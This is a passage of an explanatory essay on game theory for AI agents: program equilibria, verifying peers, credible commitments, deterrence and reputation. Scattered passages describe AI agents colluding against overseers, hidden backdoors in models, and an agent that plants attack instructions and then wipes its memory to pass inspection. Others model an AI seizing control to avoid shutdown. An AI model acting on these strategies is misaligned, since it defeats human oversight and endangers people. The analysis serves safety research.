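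Nobody knows how large k has to be for two working copies of DUPOC to cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues say that running the search is infeasible, and they prove what the programs would do instead of running them.

Some facts about a peer may also require proofs that are too long for an agent to find. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CUPOD. It cooperates with DUPOC only because its search for that proof fails. To prove that the program will cooperate, DUPOC would have to show in at most k characters that a search through proofs of up to k characters fails. Whether it can depends on an unsolved problem in logic, so an agent might defect against a harmless peer because the proof of the peer's cooperation is longer than the agent's limit.

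Levine describes programs that avoid the need for proofs by running the opponent's code and responding to what the simulated opponent does. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each occasionally acts without simulating. For example, an agent might cooperate without simulating 5% of the time and otherwise copy the simulated opponent's action. Two such agents always end up cooperating, after about 20 nested runs on average. An opponent that always attacks gets a payoff of 3 in 5% of games and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.15, compared with the 2 it could get by cooperating. This approach is more promising than proof for real AI systems because a peer could in principle simulate a trained network without understanding it.

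### A partial view of the code

Researchers have already tested language models in games where players can see each other's code, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). But a company is unlikely to show a rival all the workings of a system it depends on, so Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a signal about the opponent's code.

Suppose that neither player randomises, and that each can always swap its program for one that sends the same signal but acts differently. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the players then do exactly what they would do in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both attack. Even a very detailed signal can therefore be worthless, if none of the detail depends on how the program behaves in the real encounter. A black-box test can be worthless too, if the program can tell it from the real encounter. The memory-wiping scheme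 of Chen and colleagues prevents it from telling the two apart.

In an experiment with eight simple programs and the payoffs used above, Duclaux and colleagues varied the signal's transparency from 0, where it revealed nothing about the opponent, to 1, where it revealed the opponent's exact identity. Each program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full transparency. When the required probability was 80%, no fully cooperative equilibrium existed at a transparency of 0.47, but one did at 0.48. When it was 50%, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. When it was 100%, full transparency was necessary.

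The exact thresholds mean little outside this set of eight programs. They also depend on an assumption about a few outcomes, which nobody has been able to prove. Under the opposite assumption there is no single threshold, though full cooperation still appears when transparency is high. But the experiment shows that agents willing to accept some risk can cooperate with only an incomplete view of each other. Duclaux and colleagues consider this dangerous, because AI agents could use the same knowledge to collude against the people overseeing them.

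### From short programs to trained networks

No general test can take any agent's code and correctly report whether the agent will ever attack. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem rules out such tests for every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or that none have. For any program P, one can write an agent that first runs P in isolation and then attacks. This agent attacks only if P finishes, so a general test for attacks would reveal whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no test can do that for all programs.

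The theorem still allows proofs about particular agents. For example, a very short proof can show that a program is harmless if its only instruction is to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to write agents whose actions can't be proved either way, but the agents they study are designed to avoid this problem. A peer could follow DUPOC's example and cooperate only with agents that come with a proof. It would turn away some harmless agents because their designs are too complicated to prove anything about, so those agents would have a reason to rebuild themselves more simply.

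For today's AI systems, the number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem. A network that reads a text of limited length and calculates for a fixed number of steps always finishes, so a peer could in principle check its response to every possible text. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 words. A usable proof would have to cover them all without checking each one, which requires the network to have some structure that the proof can use.

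Training doesn't provide that structure, at least not in a form anyone can yet use. Levine writes that current methods produce illegible AI, and that even the engineers often cannot follow a system's thinking except by reading the text it writes while reasoning. Another agent cannot simply look up the system's goal in its weights. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post about how AI systems could make binding promises to one another, notes that early work on AI safety often assumed agents with compact, explicit goals. Two such agents could read each other's goals and even merge them into a joint goal. The post suggests that advanced systems might eventually redesign themselves in this direction if being readable got them better deals.

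*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest builder can hide behaviour in a trained model that no efficient inspector can detect. For some learning methods, this holds even when the inspector has full access to the weights and training data. The result concerns deliberate concealment and does not imply that ordinary training hides goals equally well. But a peer inspecting a rival's agent has to take deliberate concealment seriously, while a developer inspecting its own system has less reason to.

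### What a weak checker can verify

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A peer that cannot factor a very long number can still multiply two proposed prime factors and see whether they give that number. *Interactive proofs* extend this idea to claims that have no such short confirmation. The checker asks questions that the prover can answer reliably only if its claim is true.

Suppose a strong agent claims that two large maps of shipping routes differ in structure, so that no renaming of the ports would turn one into the other. A peer that can't work this out for itself can still test the claim. It secretly picks one of the maps at random, shuffles the names of the ports and asks the agent which map it started from. If the maps differ in structure, a strong enough agent can always tell. If they have the same structure, the shuffled map contains no clue, and the agent has to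 guess. A false claim passes one question half the time, and 20 in a row less than once in a million. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that such methods let a checker with modest computing power verify any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if settling it would take an astronomically long time.

Duclaux and colleagues used a simpler kind of checking in their formal work, without the random questions. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, and the core of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified every theorem. The researchers didn't need to trust the agents, because an invalid proof would have failed the check. They still had to get the definitions right themselves, because a proof checker does not check whether a theorem means what its users think it means. Levine gives the example of an AI tool that returns a correct proof of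 a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted.

A checker of this kind could not yet verify the claim "my goals are benign", because nobody has a definition of "goal" that picks out a property of a network's weights, and two rivals may not agree on what counts as benign. In the map example, by contrast, both sides know exactly what it means for two maps to differ in structure. Levine asks mathematicians to help define goals and beliefs precisely enough for researchers to measure them in an AI system. Until then, an agent could prove only narrower claims, for instance that a certain network produced a certain answer to a certain question. The peer would have to judge for itself how well such a fact predicts the agent's behaviour elsewhere, and a misaligned agent would choose which facts to prove with that judgement in mind.

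### Letting a peer examine a copy

An agent that cannot prove anything general about itself can still let others examine it. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that advanced AI systems could copy themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies until satisfied. The counterparts might not need to understand what they saw. A reader commenting on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* proposes that two networks could run each other's code in invented situations, such as a chance to betray the other, and see what happens.

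A peer with a working copy of another agent could do much of what usually only a developer can, such as reading its internals and running memory-wiping tests. The closest thing to this today is the auditing of models by their developers and by outsiders, which has had mixed results even with such access.

An agent that gives a peer a copy of itself takes a risk, because the peer could search the copy for weaknesses and use them in an attack. Clifton proposes that copies of both agents inspect each other and send back only the information the agents need for a bargain. The copies would have to run somewhere that neither agent could spy on.

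Another safeguard is *conditional disclosure*, in which an agent reveals its secrets only if the other first commits to an agreement. In Clifton's example, an agent keeps secret its military strength, which determines its chance of winning a fight, and the details of a new technology. It discloses both only if the other agent first commits not to use the technology against it and to settle the dispute by a lottery with the same odds as a fight. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a fight would cost each side 20, and the first agent would win 70% of the time. A fight is then worth 50 to the first agent and 10 to the second, while the lottery is worth 70 and 30. The lottery's loser must also be bound to accept the result, since it might otherwise do better by fighting.

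According to Clifton, a 2022 paper by DiGiovanni and Clifton shows that agents that can disclose information and commit conditionally always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning one they could not all improve on. They may still fail to reach it, for example if each has already committed to demands that the other cannot meet. But if such agents withhold information that would prevent a conflict, it must be because they cannot feasibly disclose it.

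AI agents might be unable to verify each other's goals for several reasons. Clifton points out that an agent that spends time designing a more transparent successor may fall behind its rivals. AI systems may also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine each other's inner workings. In very complex systems, the willingness to fight may depend on so many details that a peer could discover it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation.

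Even a perfect examination covers only the copy the peer is shown, and the owner could run a different system. If the peer can't detect the switch, the theorem about undetectable swaps applies, and the inspection achieves nothing. A digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, could confirm that a file is the one the peer examined, but not that the rival's data centre is running it. Another commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that an agent could bind itself in advance to using one network, for instance through a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can change. That would work best for actions the blockchain carries out, such as payments, but it wouldn't stop the agent from launching an attack by other means.

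*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* also warns that an agent could secretly change its environment before making itself transparent. It might leave instructions for an attack with another program, then delete its memory of doing so and remove every hostile goal. The copy would pass all the tests and would sincerely say that it meant no harm. To rule this out, the peer would have to investigate the agent's past and surroundings as well as its code.

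Agent-identity protocols solve the smaller problem of confirming who sent a message. An agent signs each message with a secret key, and others use the matching public key to check that the message came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody altered it. The signature is valid even if the message is a lie, and signatures remain valid if the owner retrains the agent and lets it keep the key, although its goals may have changed. Peers still need to confirm an agent's identity so they can connect it to its past behaviour or to the results of an earlier inspection.

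### Promises from people

People cannot offer copies of themselves for inspection, so it is hard for an AI to check a human promise. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* discusses deals with AI systems that are misaligned but not yet powerful enough to take over. The AI would agree to be safe and useful for a fixed period (such as 2026 to 2028), and humans would compensate it later if they could verify that it had complied and would spend the resources acceptably. The AI would have to decide whether to cooperate long before it was paid.

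Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that AIs are poorly placed to judge such offers because humans have so much control over them. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI* adds that humans routinely lie to AI systems in red-teaming, which means provoking a system into bad behaviour to find its faults. An AI therefore has reason to suspect that a genuine offer is another test. A peer is better placed because the agent making the promise does not control what it sees or remembers, and it can compare the promise with what it learns from other sources.

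*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends considering deals that the parties can verifiably complete in the near future, ahead of efforts to make long-term human promises more believable. Agents of similar power could also favour such deals. If two agents exchange information worth 100 in ten instalments, each has only about 10 at stake at any time and can stop as soon as the other fails to deliver. This protects them in that exchange, but it would not expose a patient agent waiting for a chance to gain much more.

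### Arbitrators, chains of trust and simple machines

Agents that cannot verify each other's intentions might rely on an outside arbitrator. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes, as its first option, an arbitrator that the agents build together, with far more computing power than any of them has. It would judge whether they mean what they promise, but would not punish anyone. If several agents of similar ability watched one another build it, each could be fairly confident that nobody had secretly biased it. A commenter asks whether this amounts to creating a single dominant power. An arbitrator able to verify every agent's intentions might also be able to overpower them, so the agents would first need a way to trust it.

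The arbitrator might also use more resources than the deals it made possible were worth, particularly since it would have to keep growing to stay ahead of the agents. According to the post, however, agents might need it only until they had made most of their valuable agreements. It is unclear how much stronger than the agents it would have to be. The post mentions the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons but whose behaviour humans still mostly cannot explain from its wiring. One commenter doubts the comparison, because biologists know which of the worm's neurons connect but not how strongly, while an inspector with an AI's weights would know both. The same commenter thinks that advanced AIs may find it easier to scrutinise a network than to hide intentions in one. The value of an arbitrator depends largely on whether that is true.

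Agents could also rely on *chains of trust*. In the post's example, agent A can trust agent B because they share many of their parts, and B can trust agent C because they have a history together. A and C can then verify an agreement through B. But trust weakens with each link. If every link is independently 95% reliable, a chain of two is about 90% reliable and a chain of five only 77%. Also, the more similar A and B are, the better B can understand A, but the more likely they are to share goals, which may make B's assurance less useful to C.

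A third approach is to hand the commitment to a machine so simple that anyone can see what it will do. The post's example is the nuclear control systems that the Soviet Union presumably built during the Cold War, which could launch a retaliatory strike based on sensor readings with very little human involvement. But a simple machine cannot represent a complicated trade agreement or adapt to unforeseen events, and according to the post, details as ordinary as the weather have nearly caused mistaken launches. The agent that sets up the machine may also have prepared a way around it.

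A delegate falls between the simple machine and the full agent. It is a separate AI that an agent trains for one negotiation while its peer watches. The peer would see the whole training process, which it never could for the agent itself. But the original agent will usually have to carry out what the delegate agrees to, and that agent's goals are still hidden.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* concludes that most of these methods suit promises better than threats because they require both sides to cooperate in the checking. An agent that stands to gain from a promise has good reason to cooperate, but the target of a threat has little reason to go through a burdensome procedure that would only confirm that the threat is real. Simple machines are the exception because their workings are visible without the target's help, and they can carry out a destructive threat more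 easily than a detailed contract.

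## Theory: how much alignment a threat of retaliation needs

An agent that cannot prove its goals may still leave a peer alone because it expects the peer to retaliate if attacked. The more the agent would lose from retaliation, the less aligned it needs to be to refrain from attacking.

Suppose one shipping agent has a single chance to break into the other's booking system. If it does, the actor gains g and the victim loses h. If the victim retaliates, the actor loses L. The victim identifies the culprit with probability d and then retaliates with probability r, so the actor's expected loss from retaliation is d·r·L.

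So far α has been the fraction of a peer's loss that an agent counts as its own. In Mohseni's model, discussed below, an agent instead gives weight α to the other side and 1 − α to itself. An agent with α = 0.5 then cares equally about both, and one with α = 1 cares only about the other side. An agent that counts its peer's loss at half its own has α = 0.5 on the old scale and α = 1/3 on the new one.

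On the new scale, the attack is worth (1 − α)(g − d·r·L) − αh to the actor. The actor holds back when this is negative, which is the same as

d·r·L > g − h·α/(1 − α).

The right-hand side is the temptation that remains after the actor allows for the victim's loss. For example, if g = 10, h = 20, L = 30, d = 0.5 and r = 0.4, then without a threat only goodwill can offset the gain of 10, and α must exceed 1/3. The threat adds an expected loss of 6, so goodwill has to offset only the remaining 4, and α need only exceed 1/6. If g rises to 100 and nothing else changes, the threat barely lowers the requirement, from 0.83 to 0.82. But if h and L also rise tenfold, the requirement with the threat stays at 1/6.

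The formula covers one encounter. Agents that expect to meet again, or that others are watching, also have a reputation to lose.

### Two groups with the same average

If ten agents each have α = 0.2, each counts the victim's loss of 20 as a loss of 5 to itself, so the attack is worth 5 to it before any retaliation. The expected penalty of 6 is larger, so it deters all ten.

A second group of ten might have two fully aligned agents and eight that are indifferent to the victim, which also gives an average α of 0.2. The two aligned agents would not attack even without a threat. The attack is worth 10 to each of the other eight, more than the expected penalty, so they all attack. Removing the threat would lead all ten agents in the first group to attack but would not change what the second group does. To deter the eight indifferent agents, the victim would have to raise the expected penalty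 above 10, for example by retaliating more than two-thirds of the time. A peer that knew only the average alignment of its rivals could not tell whether its threat was large enough.

Misaligned agents also differ in how much they would gain from an attack, so a threat may deter some of them. Let q be the share of misaligned types that it deters. A peer that holds back now loses (1 − p)(1 − q)H on average, and does better to hold back when

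p > 1 − c/((1 − q)H).

With c = 10 and H = 100, the required p was 0.9 without a threat. If the threat deters 70% of misaligned types, the required p falls to 0.67. If it deters 90%, the peer should hold back for any p above zero.

A threat also makes good behaviour less informative. Suppose p, the probability that the agent is aligned, is 0.6, and every undeterred misaligned agent attacks at its first chance. If the threat deters 70% of misaligned agents, a peaceful encounter raises p only to 0.68, because most misaligned agents are peaceful too. Without the threat, a peaceful encounter would show that the agent is aligned. A peer that relies on threats is safer for now, but it learns less about what the agent would do if the threat disappeared.

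### When one side becomes far more capable

Mohseni asks how much alignment humans need from an AI that grows far more capable than they are. In his model, humans get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest. The AI turns each unit of resources into κ units of whatever it wants, so κ measures its capability. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive humans' resources are. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, which gave them a payoff of 0.63. If AI raises s to 10, humans need only a tenth of the resources to do as well as before.

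Proposition 1 concerns an AI with no goodwill, which gives humans resources only if it gets something in return. Suppose the AI could produce 80% of its full output without human help. Cooperation is then worth 20% of its output, so it would give humans up to 20% of the resources, which is more than the 10% that they need. If it could produce 95% without them, it would give at most 5%, and humans would end up worse off than before AI. If it needed no help, it would have no reason to give them anything. Greater capability does not change these limits, because it raises the AI's output with and without human help in the same proportion.

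In the second part of the proposition, humans can threaten to destroy a fraction γ of what the AI could produce with all the resources if bargaining fails. If the AI needs no help and has no goodwill, a deal can leave humans better off than before AI only if γ exceeds the share of resources they need for their old payoff. With s = 10, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of that output.

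Proposition 3 removes both the AI's dependence and the threat, leaving only alignment. To leave humans a tenth of the resources, the AI gives up κ/10 units of its own output, and humans gain 0.63. The required alignment is therefore at least

α = (κ/10) / (κ/10 + 0.63).

This is the deterrence formula without a threat, with g = κ/10 and h = 0.63. However the two sides bargain, the bound is 0.61 when κ is 10 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the required alignment is 0.73 and 0.996, respectively.

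The requirement approaches 1 only if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to it than to humans. Mohseni also acknowledges that growth could make humans easy to satisfy. If s rises as fast as κ, the lower bound stays fixed, at 0.61 when the two are equal. He also solved the model for about 16,000 combinations of parameters. Of these, 42% required an α between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the AI's goals grew with its capability, and none did when it stayed fixed. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, and any particular value of α depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs.

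The model is about unequal parties, and two of its assumptions change when the parties are peers. First, a peer can do a lot of damage, and the damage it can do may grow with its rival's capability. Suppose a victim can destroy 5 units of its rival's output. That is half of what the rival could produce when κ is 10, but 0.5% when κ is 1,000, far below the required tenth. A peer whose weapons improve as fast as its rival's capability could still destroy half. Second, a peer loses more when a rival takes its resources, because it could have used them equally well. In the deterrence formula, h and L then rise with g, and the required α need not rise.

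If one side can destroy a tenth of its rival's output, an acceptable deal is possible but not guaranteed. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, and the threatening side would lose half of its old payoff if negotiations failed. By Mohseni's formulas, that side would have to be able to destroy about 19% of its rival's output to secure a tenth of the resources. Mohseni adds that a relationship based only on this kind of threat does not benefit both sides, because the AI would do better without the humans. A rival in the AI's position would therefore always have a reason to look for ways to remove the threat.

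### Would the victim really strike back?

Once an attack is over, retaliation may no longer help the victim. Let b be what the victim gains by retaliating, for example by recovering stolen data, and k what retaliation costs it. A selfish victim retaliates only if b exceeds k. A victim with goodwill also minds the loss L that it would inflict, so it retaliates only if

b − k > L·α/(1 − α).

With L = 30, a victim with α = 1/6 needs a net benefit of more than 6 to retaliate, and one with α = 0.5 needs more than 30. The more a victim cares about its attacker, the less the attacker has to fear. If two peers each have just enough goodwill to be deterred by a threat, they may have too much to carry out such a threat.

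An aligned agent might still retaliate to protect others. If disabling an attacker's tools would save the attacker's next three victims a loss of 20 each, a current victim that cares about them has a strong reason to disable the tools. It may also have a reason to retaliate because it cares more about its own company than about a rival's agent. An agent known to be kind to everyone and to forgive everything has neither reason.

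In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, the political scientist Frank Zagare calls a threat credible if carrying it out would be rational, and capable if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than if the target had done nothing. In the basic game, a challenger first decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the defender concedes or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger backs down or fights.

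Suppose the defender's threat is credible because it would rather fight than concede. Deterrence still fails if the challenger would rather fight than accept the status quo, because the threatened fight wouldn't hurt it enough. Now suppose that a fight is the worst outcome for both sides, so the defender would rather concede than fight. The challenger would back down if the defender resisted, so the defender can safely resist, and the challenger never makes the demand. But if the challenger would rather fight than back down, the defender concedes. Zagare concludes that deterrence requires a capable threat, one that would hurt the challenger enough, while a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient. Among peers, a victim could therefore deter an aggressor just by blocking its attack, if the aggressor is known to shrink from a real fight.

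Often the challenger does not know whether the defender would rather fight or concede. Credibility then becomes a matter of degree, and the deterrence formula gives the lowest probability of retaliation that works:

r > (g − h·α/(1 − α)) / (d·L).

In the numerical example, r must exceed 2/3 to deter an indifferent actor and 1/3 to deter an actor with α = 0.2. An actor with α above 1/3 does not need to be deterred.

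Older theories of deterrence often assumed that a state could commit itself to an irrational act of revenge. Zagare and Kilgour (2009), in *Credibility and deterrence*, argue that this assumption conflicts with rational choice theory. Zagare objects in particular to the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that being seen as fully rational does not always help a state.

Schelling also proposed a threat that a rational agent could carry out, "the threat that leaves something to chance", to which he devotes a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). Suppose a rival has seized servers worth 10 to it and 20 to their owner. The owner could start an all-out conflict in which each side would lose 300, but it would be foolish to do so over a loss of 20. It could instead take a step that carries a 5% risk of such a conflict, for instance by putting its defences on a setting that might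 misfire. Each side's expected loss is then 15, which is more than the rival gains by keeping the servers but less than the owner gains by recovering them, so the rival returns them. Any risk between 3.3% and 6.7% would work. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, suggests that the United States use this approach to deter China, at a time when US threats seem to be losing credibility.

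The threat works only if the owner loses some control. If the owner could cancel the risk at the last moment, the rival would expect it to do so. No risk is suitable if the rival values the servers more than the owner does, because any risk large enough to influence the rival is then too large for the owner to accept.

### Catching the right agent

A victim can't punish an attack that it doesn't notice. Cryptographers have designed procedures that are likely to expose cheating. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, study parties that would cheat unless they were likely to be caught. The parties want to compute something together without revealing their private data. For example, two shipping agents might want to know whether their planned routes clash without showing each other the routes.

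In one such procedure, the first agent prepares an encrypted version of the calculation for the second to run. In Aumann and Lindell's version, it prepares two copies, and the second agent picks one at random for the first to open for inspection. If the first agent has tampered with one copy, the second catches it half the time. With ten copies, nine of them opened, the chance is 90%. This probability, which Aumann and Lindell call the deterrence factor, corresponds to d in the formula. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.9 in the numerical example raises the expected penalty from 6 to 10.8, enough to deter even an actor with no goodwill.

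Undetected cheating can still succeed under the guarantee. The guarantee must also depend on how often an agent cheats, since an agent that cheats in only 1% of encounters can be caught cheating in at most 1% of them. The procedure detects only tampering with the joint calculation, not a break-in by another route.

Most attacks happen outside any procedure designed to expose them. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a defender that faces several possible attackers and sees only an uncertain signal of what happened. The defender can miss an attack, see one that did not happen, or blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, for example, US investigators blamed Iraq for breaking into military networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The team found a room of servers that the real attackers, three teenagers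 in California and Israel, had used to hide their location.

False alarms weaken a threat because an agent that may be punished anyway gains less by behaving well. Suppose the victim in the numerical example wrongly blames an innocent agent 10% of the time. Attacking then raises the agent's chance of being blamed by 40 percentage points instead of 50. The threat's effect falls from 6 to 4.8, which is less than the gain of 5 that tempts each of the ten agents with α = 0.2, so all ten attack.

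One agent's aggression can also embolden the others. Suppose a victim knows that one of two agents attacked it, and it retaliates against any agent that is at least 40% likely to be guilty. If the two are equally suspect, each is 50% likely to be guilty, so both have reason to hold back. If the first becomes four times as likely to attack as the second, the victim's suspicion of the second falls to 20%, and the second can attack without provoking retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that this effect holds generally in their model. The effect also gives attackers a reason to imitate the most suspect agent. According to US officials, Russian military hackers did this at the 2018 Winter Olympics by attacking through North Korean internet addresses.

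Better detection can weaken deterrence. If a new sensor reveals attacks without showing clearly who carried them out, the defender becomes less sure whom to blame when an alarm goes off, and may retaliate less. Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender should direct extra retaliation at the attackers that are easiest to identify and most responsive to threats, even if others are more aggressive. In the earlier comparison, a slightly stronger threat could deter a partly aligned agent that is close to holding back, but would not deter an indifferent agent with much to gain.

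### Automatic retaliation

A peer could make its threat of retaliation credible by handing it to a program that the peer cannot stop. In the numerical example, this raises r to 1 and the expected penalty to 15, enough to deter an actor with no goodwill. It would also let an aligned agent make a threat that it would not want to carry out. Zagare and Kilgour's objection to irrational commitments has less force here, because a program follows its instructions whether or not retaliation is rational. The rival still has to believe that the program is running and that nobody can switch it off.

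Such a program would also act on false alarms. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each day, it would have a 31% chance of retaliating against an innocent peer within a year. If two peers each ran such a program, the chance that at least one would do so is 52%. The other program would then respond to a real attack.

A successful threat makes alarms less trustworthy. Suppose the alarm sounds in half of all attacks and in 5% of the periods without one. If an attack occurs in 10% of periods, about 53% of alarms are real. If the threat reduces attacks to 1% of periods, only about 9% are. This is why Baliga and colleagues find that a defender benefits from committing in advance, but should not always commit to retaliating more after every signal. It may do better to promise a strong response to clear evidence and, for ambiguous evidence, a weaker response than it would give without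 a commitment. An automatic response is also less dangerous if someone can reverse it. A program that freezes a rival's deposit is therefore safer than one that destroys a data centre, because the money can be returned after a false alarm.

### When both sides strike first

Retaliation comes too late if the first strike settles the conflict. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that receives a reward of 1 in each period until humans shut it down. The AI can instead seize control at a one-time loss of C, after which nobody can shut it down. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds.

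Suppose the AI values each period at 99% of the previous one and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per period. Cooperating is worth about 50 to it and seizing control is worth 99 minus C, so it attacks if C is below about 49. An AI that values each period at 90% of the previous one and faces a 10% risk attacks only if C is below 3.7. Saklakov represents alignment as a very high C, and partial alignment would raise C by less. If a takeover's only downside were a loss of 100 to humans, the first AI would refrain if its α exceeded about 0.33.

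Saklakov's second theorem adds the humans' response. It states that if the AI would lose nothing by attacking and both sides know it, humans will try to shut it down first and the AI will fight. If the AI would lose by attacking, peace can be an equilibrium. The argument is informal, and its conclusion is too strong when the AI is exactly indifferent. An indifferent AI has no reason to abandon peace, so peace is still an equilibrium, though a fragile one. Saklakov compares the situation to a game with both a peaceful and a violent equilibrium, in which the outcome depends partly on what each side expects.

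The theorem concerns humans and a single AI that is certain to win. For several AI systems, Saklakov only conjectures that one with an incentive to seize power could draw the others into conflict. Between equals, an attempt to seize power could easily fail. Suppose the more patient AI would win half the time and be destroyed otherwise. Attacking is now worth 49.5 minus C, less than the 50 it gets by cooperating, so it would not attack even if C were zero. But if the risk of shutdown doubles to 2% per period, cooperation is worth only about 34, and the AI attacks if C is below about 16.

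Fear alone could cause such a change. If a peer grows more nervous and more likely to strike, the agent has more reason to strike first, which justifies the peer's fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asks whether rational players who understand this cycle can still fall victim to it. In the example they can, even though neither agent has become less aligned. Retaliation is most useful here if each side can absorb a first strike and still respond, because then neither has to act on its fear in a hurry.

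A rival's growing strength creates a similar danger. In Mohseni's two-period game, humans either freeze an AI's progress and keep their current deal, or let it grow stronger and bargain again. In his numerical example, when the AI has no goodwill, humans freeze progress in 65% of the possible later situations, even though both sides could have gained by continuing. This rises to 86% when α is 0.8, because a partly aligned AI gives humans a better deal at first, so they have more to lose if it later grows strong enough to change the terms. These freezes disappear once α exceeds about 0.995. A peer may therefore have a stronger reason to stop a fairly generous rival from pulling ahead than to stop a selfish one.

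### Hidden assets and decisive strikes

Deterrence assumes that the victim survives the attack, can find the attacker and can destroy something the attacker values. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might violate all three assumptions. It could move factories and computers underground or into space, where its rivals could not see them, and attack as soon as it had invented a weapon they could not stop. It also would not need many human helpers who might leak the plan.

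By the deterrence formula, the threat loses most of its effect if the actor can hide its assets or make retaliation much less likely. If the actor in the numerical example hides 80% of the assets it could lose, L falls from 30 to 6, and the α needed to deter it rises from 1/6 to 0.31. If its first strike instead makes the victim only a tenth as likely to retaliate, the α needed is 0.32. Both are close to the 1/3 needed without any threat.

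A peer of similar ability could also hide its retaliatory force, which would keep r high even after a devastating first strike, as nuclear missile submarines do for states. The balance depends on whether weapons are easier to hide than the things an agent wants to protect. An agent that cares about a visible city or a working trade network has something to lose wherever it puts its computers, while an agent that only wants more copies of itself to survive could spread them over many secret places. If one agent could go from equal to overwhelming strength before its peers noticed, their threats would deter it only during the build-up, when an attack on it might look unprovoked. Peers could agree not to build superintelligence, but each would then have to verify that no rival was building it in secret.

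## Theory: reputation, policing and alliances among many agents

In a single encounter, a selfish victim retaliates only if doing so leaves it better off. If it expects further encounters, or other agents are watching, it may benefit in the long run from retaliation that leaves it worse off at first, because retaliating can discourage the next attack.

### A small chance of facing a committed retaliator

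Suppose ten rivals each get one chance, in turn, to break into a shipping agent's booking system, and each sees what happened to those before it. An attack is worth 0.5 to a rival if the agent lets it pass and −0.5 if the agent retaliates. The agent gets 2 for each rival that stays away, 0 for each attack it lets pass and −1 for each attack it retaliates against.

The economist Reinhard Selten showed that a reputation for toughness is impossible here if the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. When the tenth rival attacks, the victim has no later rivals to deter, so it doesn't retaliate. The tenth rival will therefore attack whatever happened before, so retaliating against the ninth wouldn't deter it. The same reasoning applies back to the first rival, so all ten attack.

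Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, modified Selten's game so that rivals assign a small probability t to the victim being *committed*, meaning it gains from retaliating and always does so. An ordinary victim can then profit by imitating a committed one.

Let b be the value of an unpunished attack, here 0.5. Punishment lowers that value by 1, so a rival stays away if the chance of retaliation exceeds b. When only one rival is left, an ordinary victim never retaliates, so t itself must exceed b. When n rivals are left and t is small, an ordinary victim retaliates just often enough to leave the next rival undecided, which requires raising that rival's estimate to b^(n−1). By Bayes' rule, retaliation raises the estimate from t to t divided by the overall chance of retaliation. That chance must therefore be t/b^(n−1), and it exceeds b when

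t > b^n.

With ten rivals left, t need only exceed 0.5^10, or about 0.001. With three left, it must exceed 0.125, and with one left, it must exceed 0.5. The result is the same if a single rival has ten chances to attack.

If t is 0.1, the first seven rivals don't attack, even though the victim is 90% likely to be bluffing. The eighth attacks because the chance of retaliation is only 0.4. If the victim doesn't retaliate, it reveals that it was bluffing, and the last two rivals attack as well. If it does retaliate, the ninth rival's estimate of the probability that the victim isn't bluffing rises to 0.25, which leaves that rival indifferent between attacking and staying away.

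More tempting attacks take more future rounds to deter. If b is 0.9, ten rounds lower the required t only to 0.35, and it takes 66 rounds to bring it below 0.001. In the deterrence formula, b is g/L when the victim always identifies its attacker. With the earlier g = 10 and L = 30, three rounds lower the required t to 0.037 for an indifferent attacker. A little goodwill in the attacker makes a reputation for retaliation much more effective. An attacker with α = 0.2 is tempted only half as much, which halves b and lowers the required t to 0.005.

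Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar conclusions from a model in which competitors have a different doubt: they think an established firm might be following a fixed rule, such as always punishing newcomers. As the probability they assign to this approaches zero, so does the chance that the firm has to punish anyone, but the chance that a punishment deters later competitors does not. Rivals may well suspect an AI agent of following a fixed rule, since its owner could have connected it to a program that retaliates automatically.

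Milgrom and Roberts cite government studies reporting that shipping lines used "fighting ships" early in the twentieth century to undercut new competitors. But they say it is hard to tell whether the lines did this to deter other companies from entering the market.

Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt, and they say that game theory provides no basis for choosing one. If everyone knew that a developer had trained its agent never to retaliate, t would be zero and Selten's argument would apply again. Impatience also weakens the effect. In the example, an ordinary victim that values each round at less than a third of the previous one does not retaliate even against the first attack.

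### When both sides want to look tough

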